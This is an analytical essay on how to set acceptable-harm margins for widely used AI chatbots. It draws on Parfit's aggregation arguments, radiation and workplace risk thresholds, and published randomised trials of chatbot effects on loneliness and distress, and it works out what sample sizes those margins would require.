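Competing firms would also face different limits. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than 100 million for Perplexity, an AI search company. These figures aren't comparable with ChatGPT's, which counts weekly users. If both firms had the same allowance, Perplexity's margin would be about ten times as large as Google's, even if they used identical models. Worse, a hundred small firms could each run the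 model that caused one event per 5 billion messages. If each firm handled 10 billion messages a year, it would cause about two events and pass easily, but together the firms would cause about 200.

One way to avoid this is to share a single allowance among all firms in proportion to their use. Each firm then has the same margin, which is the allowance divided by the total number of messages sent to all chatbots. The margin still shrinks as the market grows, but a company can't loosen it by splitting its product between subsidiaries.

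Another way is to fix the margin, say at one event per 10 billion messages, and let the total harm grow with use. The argument is that benefits grow too. If a million people each gain something from a chatbot at a small risk, each person is no worse off when a billion people use it with the same benefit and risk.

One reason to still expect more from large deployments is that making a model safer costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose a fix costs 10 million dollars to develop and prevents one serious event per billion messages. A firm that handles 10 billion messages a year would prevent ten events in the first year, at a million dollars each. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the same fix would prevent about 940 events, at roughly 11,000 dollars each. A large firm could therefore be expected to make improvements that would be too expensive for a small one, and its margin should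 be tighter at least to that extent.

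## Should tiny harms spread over many people be added up?

Allowing 100 hospital admissions a year or 1,000 extra people above a distress cutoff leads to a minuscule margin per interaction (one user message plus the chatbot's reply). In the first case, 100 people end up in hospital, although each user's risk was only about 1 in 7 million. In the second, each of the 1,000 people becomes about 0.0001 points more distressed over a year, as does every other user. Ignoring the distress is therefore much easier to defend than ignoring the admissions. In either case, an estimate of a tiny effect may also be too unreliable to multiply by a billion.

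### Harms that nobody notices

The best-known argument for adding up tiny harms comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that one turn makes, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

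Each of Parfit's "Harmless Torturers" used to inflict severe pain on one victim, but now adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand victims. If severe pain is 100 units, a torturer now adds 0.1 units per victim, which still totals 100. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

Parfit argues that pain can get worse without the person noticing, and his argument also works for a chatbot. Suppose each reply adds 0.01 points of distress, none of it fades, and users can't notice the change from any single reply. If unnoticed changes can't make users worse off, then no reply makes them worse off. By the same rule, they are still no worse off after 1,000 replies, when they are 10 points more distressed, which is absurd. The only way to keep the rule and avoid this conclusion is to accept that steps that each leave users no worse off can together make them worse off. But then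 the replies together do harm even though no single reply does, and Parfit argues that contributing to such a series can still be wrong.

A limit based on what people notice therefore has to cover everything a person receives from the chatbot, rather than each message or update. Otherwise, each update could pass a test against the previous version while users become steadily more distressed, just as successive drugs can become less effective through biocreep.

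The example with 1,000 people is different, because the chatbot leaves nobody in severe distress. One person would have to suffer about 80,000 harms of 0.0001 points to reach 8 points, roughly the increase that people notice on average. Parfit describes a closer case, in which only one torturer comes to work one morning and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once, knowing that nobody else will. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but admits that many people disagree and that their view is "not implausible". He prefers to base his argument on what a group does together.

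The margin of d = 0.000005 therefore depends on Parfit's more controversial claim, that unnoticeable harms count even when they never build up in any one person. If they do count, the allowance of 1,000 people permits more harm than it appears to, because an extra 0.0001 points for 1.2 billion users adds up to roughly as much distress as 6,000 people each becoming 20 points worse. Someone who would accept only 1,000 people becoming that much worse needs a margin about six times smaller.

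Researchers chose the questionnaire's cutoff, and crossing it does not in itself change a person's life. But if a slight increase in distress sometimes causes a very distressed person to self-harm, that person suffers a grave harm. The shift in everyone's score is then better described as a tiny risk of self-harm for each user.

### Tiny chances of a serious harm

Parfit thinks the case for adding up is stronger for small chances than for imperceptible benefits. He finds it plausible that a benefit nobody can perceive is not a benefit, but not that a very small chance is not a chance. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. There are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. The engineers would ignore the risk from every component, and there would be a catastrophe about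 every ten days.

He makes the same calculation for voting. In a large, closely contested state, the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election is about one in 100 million. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory, which can easily be worth the trouble of voting.

Messages are like the reactor components. If the chatbot's harm per message is exactly at the margin, no single message is worth worrying about, but a year's messages will lead to about 100 hospital admissions. It is practically certain that some people will go to hospital, even though nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

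Radiation protection uses the same reasoning. Under the linear no-threshold model, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most national rules follow, notes in its 2007 recommendations that doses can be added together under this assumption. The sum over a group of people is called the collective dose. If 1,000 people receive 1 millisievert each, the model predicts as many cancers as if 100 people received 10 millisieverts each.

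*Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises Parfit's question about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic gas leak at Bhopal. Besides the people who died or fell ill, many others suffered effects that were allegedly imperceptible, painless and only slightly harmful. If such an effect is a slightly higher chance of cancer, the linear model implies that some of these people will become seriously ill. If it is only a trace of damage that never leads to illness, adding it up again depends on the more controversial claim.

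### Where "one in a million" comes from

Regulators disregard some risks to individuals as too small to act on. The level below which they do so is called a de minimis threshold, and the most common one is one in a million. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces this threshold to 1959, when a scare over weedkiller in cranberries led the US government to ask its National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what level. Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a risk of one in 100 million as "virtual safety", but did not derive the number from anything.

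The FDA later had to decide when to trust a laboratory test that found no residue of a cancer-causing drug in meat. A crude test will find no residue even when there is plenty, just as a small trial will find no significant harm even when there is some. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), the FDA required tests to be sensitive enough to detect any residue that would give a person a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, calculated on very cautious assumptions. In its 1977 rule on the livestock hormone DES, the FDA called this risk "of insignificant public health concern" and compared it with the chance of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 4,000 per year. The one-in-a-million standard was therefore a smallest effect size of interest for a test, and it was a hundred times looser than the level Mantel and Bryan had proposed.

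Kelly concluded that the one-in-a-million threshold has "no scientific or regulatory basis". That fairly describes its origin, but any such threshold is a choice. A bigger problem for AI is that the threshold doesn't account for the number of people exposed. A lifetime risk of one in a million meant about three cancers a year among the roughly 220 million Americans of 1977, but would mean about 17 a year among 1.2 billion chatbot users.

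After a court ruling in 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted two benchmarks for added lifetime cancer risk, according to the National Academies. It might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, but wanted no more than 1 in a million for as many people as possible. A chatbot company could likewise set one limit for most users and another for, say, people who discuss suicidal thoughts with the chatbot every day.

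In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Over a 70-year life, this is 70 times looser than a lifetime limit of one in a million. HSE considers a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In June 2025, HSE was moving this framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

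Companies must still take reasonably practicable precautions when a risk falls below HSE's lower threshold, and HSE may step in even when the average risk is small. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, or around 40 deaths a year in a population of about 57 million. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. It also acknowledges that a low risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept, for instance after a railway disaster.

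HSE is stricter still when many people could die at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At that limit, accidents that each killed exactly 50 people would average one death per century. HSE warns that this criterion may not suit very different hazards, but a faulty chatbot update that reaches all users on the same day is like an industrial accident in that it could harm many people at once.

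### Many exemptions at once

If 1,000 products each add a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, someone who uses them all faces an added risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. This equals HSE's upper limit for workers and is ten times its limit for the public, even though each product alone is at the threshold HSE calls broadly acceptable.

HSE answers that many low-risk activities also make people safer. Electricity kills some people every year, but it saves many more by powering lifts, lighting and life-support machines. This is a good answer for electricity, but a chatbot company would need evidence that its product prevents serious harm as well as causing it. A thousand convenient products that save no lives, each with a yearly risk of 1 in a million, would still add up to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

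Exemptions also encourage companies to divide a product into parts small enough to qualify. The ICRP warns against artificially subdividing a source of radiation to avoid protective action, and equally against lumping sources together to exaggerate the need for it. An AI company could subdivide its chatbot by testing the voice mode, memory and medical answers separately, each against the full threshold.

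Rounding can also hide the total harm. The ICRP notes that when the expected number of extra cases is below one, the most likely number is zero. Many small AI companies could therefore each truthfully report that their most likely number of serious events was zero, even if together they caused dozens.

### Estimates too uncertain to multiply

The ICRP's model allows doses to be added across people, but the ICRP warns against using the sum to predict deaths. Suppose a billion people each receive one microsievert of radiation, about as much as a person gets from natural sources in four hours. The collective dose is 1,000 sieverts. At a risk of about 5% per sievert, the model predicts about 50 cancer deaths. The ICRP calls such calculations unreasonable for trivial exposures in large populations, because the linear model hides large biological and statistical uncertainties.

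One reason for the uncertainty is that much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their dose all at once. Beyea (2012) notes that until 2005, essentially no large study had directly shown a risk from radiation received over a long period. The true number of deaths in the example is zero if the risk disappears at very low doses, and 100 if the risk per unit of dose is twice what the model assumes.

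*Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) repeated the ICRP's advice and called the resulting numbers "more misleading than informative". According to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*, the UN's scientific committee on radiation also advises against multiplying doses at or below natural background levels by large numbers of people.

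The harm could still be above zero, and a real total of 50 deaths would still matter. The ICRP adds up doses to compare safety measures, for example when deciding whether a few workers should receive large doses or many workers small ones. Where doses vary widely, it wants analysts to report them in separate bands, each with its own population, average dose and uncertainty. It also says the much larger exposure from natural sources doesn't justify paying less attention to man-made sources that are easier to control.

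For AI systems, the warning matters most when researchers extrapolate from large effects to tiny ones. Suppose a trial finds that very upsetting conversations add 2 points of distress. If researchers assume that a reply one ten-thousandth as upsetting adds 0.0002 points and multiply this by a billion users, the total is as unreliable as the 50 cancer deaths. But if they examined a random tenth of a year's messages and established that the chatbot had caused ten hospital admissions, they could multiply by ten to estimate the year's total. This is ordinary sampling, and a confidence interval would show how uncertain the estimate is.

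Uncertainty shouldn't count in the company's favour either. An effect too small to measure could be zero or several times the limit, and with a billion users the difference could be thousands of people harmed. A company that calls its estimate too uncertain to add up has not shown that the total harm is small. The ICRP's objection applies less to dividing an allowance by the number of messages, because this sets a limit without predicting deaths. Radiation regulators use the linear model in a similar way to set dose limits.

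### Small claims against large ones

Some philosophers object to weighing a total of trivial harms against a serious one, even when the estimates are perfect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks he must be rescued however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. If the harms were added up and each viewer's disappointment counted for a millionth of his pain, the total for a billion viewers would be a thousand times his pain.

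Scanlon leaves open whether a large number of somewhat less serious harms, such as blindness, could outweigh a death. Frances Kamm argues in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that if a doctor can save only one of two people, the fact that saving one would also cure a third person's sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) turns this middle position, called limited aggregation, into a rule. The strength of a person's claim depends on how much they stand to gain or lose and how badly off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The side whose counted claims have the greater total strength should prevail.

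Voorhoeve's rule differs from a de minimis threshold, which dismisses a small harm regardless of what it is weighed against. Under the rule, 0.0001 points of distress would not count against a life, but it could count against an equally trivial benefit, such as saving each user a moment's typing. The rule therefore gives no fixed margin for distress. When trivial harms compete only with trivial benefits, the rule adds up both.

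The rule can also give bad results when decisions are repeated. Parfit describes commuters who each save time by driving but slow down everyone else. Suppose a driver saves five minutes and delays 1,000 others by two seconds each. If two seconds is too little to count against five minutes, the rule permits driving. But if 1,000 people reason this way, each saves five minutes and loses about 33. Anyone who accepts limited aggregation should therefore apply it to a company's whole policy rather than to each product decision separately.

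For the hospital admissions, the answer depends on whether we consider people's claims before or after we know who will be harmed. Suppose the company could prevent all 100 by having the chatbot ask an extra question before it gives medical advice. Once we know who ends up in hospital, their claims are so strong that the inconvenience to other users doesn't count, however many users there are. Beforehand, each user faces a risk of 1 in 7 million, and saving a few seconds a day might be worth that risk. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would if we knew who would be harmed. This seems right when the harm is practically certain to happen to somebody, but following this rule strictly would make it hard to justify delivering pizzas by car.

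### How far apart the margins are

With 700 million users sending 936 billion messages a year, the different rules allow these numbers of serious events:

| Rule | Extra serious events allowed per year | Margin: one event per |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk of one in a million, over 70 years | 10 | 94 billion messages |
| Total allowance of 100 events | 100 | 9.4 billion messages |
| Yearly risk of one in a million | 700 | 1.3 billion messages |
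| Yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 | 70,000 | 13 million messages |

One of the two one-in-a-million rules is stricter than the total allowance and the other is looser, so a limit on individual risk isn't always looser than a limit on total harm. (HSE's thresholds are for deaths, so applying them to hospital admissions is stricter than HSE's own use.) The two approaches differ in what happens when the chatbot grows. With 1.2 billion users, each sending as many messages as before, the margins based on individual risk stay the same and the yearly one-in-a-million rule allows 1,200 events, while the total allowance still permits 100.

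For distress, adding up tiny harms gives a yearly limit of d = 0.000005. Ignoring any change too small for people to notice would allow about d = 0.4, which is more than 80,000 times as large, and over 100 million extra people above the cutoff. Neither is a good margin, because the looser one would allow an obvious public health disaster and the stricter one depends on counting changes that may make no difference to anyone.

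A better approach is to count the people whom the chatbot makes noticeably more distressed. Suppose it adds 8 points of distress for one user in a million and none for anyone else. The average increase is 0.000008 points, about a twelfth of the strict limit, so the chatbot would pass even though 1,200 people would be noticeably more distressed. If it instead added 0.00011 points to everyone's score, it would fail, although nobody could tell the difference. Counting people treats distress like hospital admissions, where each person has a small chance of a harm that would matter to them. The case for adding up such harms is much stronger.

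## What margins could trials with people rule out?

A randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, is the most direct way to measure the chatbot's effects on people. An interaction here means everything one person does with the chatbot during a trial, from a single 20-minute conversation to four weeks of daily use, because that is what the published trials measure.

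### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to show that a chatbot adds less than some margin d of distress, in standard deviations, and they put n people in each group, or arm, of the trial. The standard error of the difference between the two arms is √(2/n). To pass a non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the chatbot truly has no effect, the observed difference will be no more than 0.84 standard errors above zero in 80% of trials. So the trial has an 80% chance of passing when the margin is 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors away from zero. Solving for n gives:

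n per arm = 2 × (z for the error rate + z for power)² ÷ d²

Here the two z values are 1.645 and 0.84, so n is about 12.4 ÷ d². On the distress scale from the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the numbers are:

| Margin (d) | Points of distress | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,240 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4,950 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 124,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 12 million |
| 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 495 billion |

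Ruling out a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. The last row uses the yearly limit that followed from allowing 1,000 extra people above a distress cutoff. A trial with that margin would need about 60 times the world's population in each arm.

Money runs out much earlier. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial that paid people up to $102 each to give up AI and paid those in the comparison group $28 each. At those rates, paying participants would cost about $160,000 for a margin of 0.1, $16 million for 0.01 and $1.6 billion for 0.001.

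The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes the chatbot has no effect. If the chatbot adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress and the margin is 0.1, the trial needs 4,950 people per arm instead of 1,240. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the trial needs 1,570 per arm at the regulators' stricter 2.5% error rate. A two-sided equivalence test at 5% needs 1,710, because it has to rule out effects beyond the margin in both directions.

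### What the published trials rule out

The formula also gives the smallest margin that a trial with n people per arm has an 80% chance of ruling out, which is about 3.5 divided by the square root of n.

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which paired a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025 version) reports that people who used either voice were less lonely at the end than people who typed, and that people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own.

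The current abstract on MIT's page reports no significant effects from the conditions in the retitled paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The March comparisons were already hard to interpret because the analysis held daily usage constant, and usage was partly a result of the condition. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day talking to the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes typing. Matching a typist with a talker at five minutes a day therefore compares a keen typist with a reluctant talker, which undoes some of the randomisation.

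Neither version can show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues note that the small fall in loneliness over the four weeks could be due to holidays or the season. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people were not randomly assigned to use it more. The trial did compare three modes, each with about 327 people, which is enough to test a margin of roughly 0.19 without any statistical adjustment.

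*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial from the UK AI Security Institute. Each of 2,302 people had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice group than in the control group, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.15 lower. Well-being was a combined score from several questionnaires, and such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1. Two to three weeks later, the advice group's well-being was 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

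The later result would meet a margin of 0.1, but it supports only the narrow claim that one conversation about a personal problem leaves people no more than 0.07 worse off a few weeks later than one conversation about hobbies with the same chatbot. The trial also removed harmful replies before participants saw them, a safeguard that ordinary products may lack.

Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, which an average doesn't show. Between 6% and 8% did in each condition, with no detectable difference between conditions. If the nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had around 256 people, so even identical observed rates wouldn't rule out about 3 extra people in every 100 getting worse.

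The tightest intervals come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal computations of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, and the interval excluded any worsening beyond 0.02.

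These intervals compare warm chatbots with cold ones, and only on the outcomes in question. The warm versions also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. A company could therefore truthfully report that warmth has a negligible effect on average emotional health while selling a chatbot that more people find hard to give up.

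The smaller trials rule out much less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day either with Replika, a companion chatbot, or on word games. After three weeks, they found no significant difference in loneliness or social health among the 155 who finished. With 78 and 77 people in the two groups, even an observed difference of zero would have had a 95% interval of about ±0.31 standard deviations. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks chatting daily with a supportive chatbot, texting another student or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, but with about 99 students per group, the same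 calculation gives an interval of about ±0.28 standard deviations.

A large trial can have the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirmed their views), a neutral chatbot, a challenging chatbot or no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (d = 0.20), but they did not feel significantly less understood by other people (d = −0.08, p = 0.295). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.23 worse to 0.07 better, which includes a harm as large as the difference in satisfaction.

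In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI sites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. This means that two weeks of ordinary AI use added about 0.10 standard deviations to loneliness. If the margin were 0.1, the estimate would equal the margin, and the trial could not show whether the harm was above or below it.

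The table gives the largest harm in each trial's 95% interval, for outcomes where the results allow the calculation:

| Trial | People | What the chatbot was compared with | Outcome | Largest harm not excluded (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | A colder version | Emotional health | 0.05 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | A chat about hobbies with the same model | Well-being weeks later | 0.07 |
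| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Two weeks without AI | Loneliness | 0.19 |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 1,364 | A neutral chatbot | Feeling understood by people | 0.23 |
| UBC Psychology | 296 | A daily journal | Loneliness | about 0.28 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Word games | Loneliness | about 0.31 |

The last two figures assume an observed difference of zero and no adjustment for how lonely people were at the start. The only trials that would clearly meet a margin of 0.1 compared one chatbot conversation with another.

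None of these trials seems to have set a margin for harm, though some researchers set margins for other questions in 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British trial of whether people are harder to persuade once they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. The researchers registered their equivalence bounds before collecting data, and calculated that their equivalence test had an 89.4% chance of succeeding if the true effect was zero. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people cooperate less in a group when they are told that one member is an AI. Its margin was 5 tokens out of a stake of 100, or about 0.24 standard deviations. The interval excluded effects larger than about 4 tokens, but the researchers had not registered the test in advance, so a sceptic could suspect that they fitted the margin to the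 data.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a 200-person experiment on whether conversations with AI shift people's values, reports with each null result the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting. With 50 people in each of its four groups, the study had an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect by Cohen's benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a small one. The reported minimum comes from a power calculation, though, and a confidence interval would better show which effects the data rule out.

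### Compared with what?

In every trial in the table except the deactivation trial, researchers chose what the chatbot would replace for participants. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this choice can determine whether a chatbot looks harmful. He begins with a study in *Science* that called AI sycophancy "prevalent and harmful". Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise.

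Tappin accepts that this measures the effect of more sycophancy against less. But in one experiment the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, most people would instead have talked to a husband, a sister or a colleague, who might have taken their side even more readily than the sycophantic chatbot. The study also reported that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Compared with a loyal friend, a sycophantic chatbot might make people *more* willing to apologise, but nobody has tested this.

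There is more evidence on loneliness. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with GPT-3, chatting with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. GPT-3 and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and YouTube and solitude did not reduce it. In the British Columbia trial, where the contact lasted two weeks, only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did about as well as a journal.

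Trials that compare using AI with not using it also have conflicting results. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports that people who used ChatGPT for three weeks had fewer depressive symptoms than people who received nothing. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an AI well-being app for a semester became less lonely than the control group, though by only 0.03 standard deviations. But the heavy users in the deactivation trial became less lonely when they stopped using AI. The trials involved different products and people, and they also tested different changes. Giving someone a new tool may not have the opposite effect to taking a familiar one away.

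A total harm allowance covers the extra harm compared with what would have happened otherwise, so the chatbot should be compared with what its users would have done without it, which is usually a mixture of things. In the first example, average distress was 42 after the chatbot, 40 after a web search, 35 after talking to a friend and 45 after doing nothing. Suppose that without the chatbot, half of its users would have searched the web, 30% would have talked to a friend and 20% would have done nothing. Then the chatbot adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.5 points of distress. With the same four scores, if 30% would have searched, 10% would have talked to a friend and 60% would have done nothing, the chatbot removes half a point.

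Tappin therefore wants evidence on what chatbots replace, for whom and how much, but warns that it is hard to collect. Records of web use miss what people do offline, and people are unreliable judges of what they would have done. A deactivation trial avoids part of this problem because participants find their own replacements. Of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 7.7% said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for a recipe. But the trial shows only what people do when they give up AI for a short time while others keep using it. Tappin points out that once nearly everyone uses chatbots, a friend someone would have called may be unavailable because they are using one too.

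### Getting more out of the same number of people

Researchers have several ways to test a smaller margin without recruiting more people. The cheapest is to measure everyone before the trial starts and adjust for their starting scores. People vary a lot in how lonely they are, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the trial. If starting scores explain 45% of the variation in final scores, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency* assumed, the trial needs only 55% as many people, or about 680 per arm for a margin of 0.1. Loneliness is even more stable. In the March 2025 text of the MIT and OpenAI trial, the coefficient linking initial to final loneliness was 0.88, which suggests that starting scores explain about three-quarters of the variation and that about 280 people per arm would be enough.

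Measuring people several times during the trial also increases precision. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, but found a significant effect of 0.10. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045, whereas a single comparison of 306 people with 319 would have had a standard error of 0.08. By adjusting for starting scores and using five rounds of questionnaires, they got as much precision as a single comparison of about three times as many people.

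In a within-person design, each participant spends some weeks with the chatbot and some without, in random order. If a person's scores in the two periods have a correlation of 0.8, a margin of 0.1 takes about 250 people in total, compared with nearly 2,500 in the ordinary design. This works only if the effect of the first period has disappeared before the second begins. In the deactivation trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group two weeks afterwards, by 0.16 standard deviations. In a within-person trial, that benefit would have carried over into the weeks with AI and made them look better than they were. The design therefore suits effects that fade quickly, which are the least likely to build up.

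Companies can run much larger trials by changing the product for a random share of users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users over one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group's news feeds and some of the negative posts from another's, and each group had its own control group. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, and the same was true of negative posts and negative words. Both effects were about d = 0.02. Facebook had not asked these users for specific consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of consent.

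Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's Facebook experiment had about 155,000 people in each group, enough to test a margin of d = 0.009. They gave their smallest effect as d = 0.001 and argued that even this mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The 0.001 is probably an error, because with a standard error of about 0.0036, their reported p-value of 0.007 corresponds to an effect of about 0.01, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

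An AI company could test a smaller margin. If OpenAI randomly assigned all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to two equal groups, it could test a margin of about 0.00014, or 0.003 points of distress, which is still almost 30 times the limit of 0.000005. The experiment would also probably compare two versions of ChatGPT, since a company is unlikely to switch off its product for half of its customers. Repeated comparisons between versions are open to biocreep, as successive drug approvals are.

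The remaining method is to test at high exposure and extrapolate down to a single message. Suppose a trial with 1,240 people per arm has each user send 1,000 messages and rules out a total effect larger than 0.1. If every message has the same effect and nothing fades, no single message adds more than 0.0001. This limit is a thousand times smaller than the one from testing a single message, but still 20,000 times larger than the margin of 5 billionths for one message under the same assumptions.

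The extrapolation also assumes a linear relationship, but Kirk and colleagues found curved ones. Engagement and attachment were highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. Researchers who had tested only the warmest version and scaled its effect down would have underestimated the effect of a moderately warm chatbot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were moderately warm. Effects also changed over time. People rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

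Researchers also cannot ethically assign people at random to heavy use of a product to find out whether it harms them. Luettgau and colleagues say they limited each participant to a single conversation partly for ethical and safety reasons, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only about five minutes a day. The deactivation trial avoids this problem by paying people who already use AI heavily to stop.

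### When a larger trial stops helping

All of these methods reduce chance error. The observed difference between two arms also contains systematic error, which stays the same however many people take part.

Dropout is the easiest source of error to quantify. In the deactivation trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Suppose people who drop out are lonelier than people who stay, by the same amount in both groups. Both groups then look less lonely than they are, and the control group more so because more of its members left. The error in the comparison is the gap in dropout, about 0.117, multiplied by the difference in loneliness between people who drop out and people who stay.

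Dropout of this kind isn't alarming for an effect of 0.10. It could produce the whole effect only if the leavers were less lonely than the stayers by about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results after reweighting their data to allow for dropout. But for a margin of 0.01, a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations between leavers and stayers would be enough to bias the estimate by the whole margin. For a margin of 0.001, a difference of less than 0.01 would be enough.

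Better retention reduces this error but doesn't remove it. About 95% of participants in the UK trial returned for the second session, with no detectable difference between conditions. If dropout had still differed by one percentage point, and those who left had been half a standard deviation worse off, the error would have been 0.005 standard deviations. That is small compared with a margin of 0.1 but a thousand times the limit of 0.000005.

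People who give up AI for two weeks also know they have given it up. They may expect to feel better, or guess what the researchers hope to find, and answer accordingly. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to abstain for one day partly to reduce this problem. They also paid each person who abstained for two weeks 80 dollars, and each person in the control group less than 6 dollars. If the extra money and the expectations together shifted the answers by 0.02 standard deviations, that shift would be a fifth of the effect and twice a margin of 0.01.

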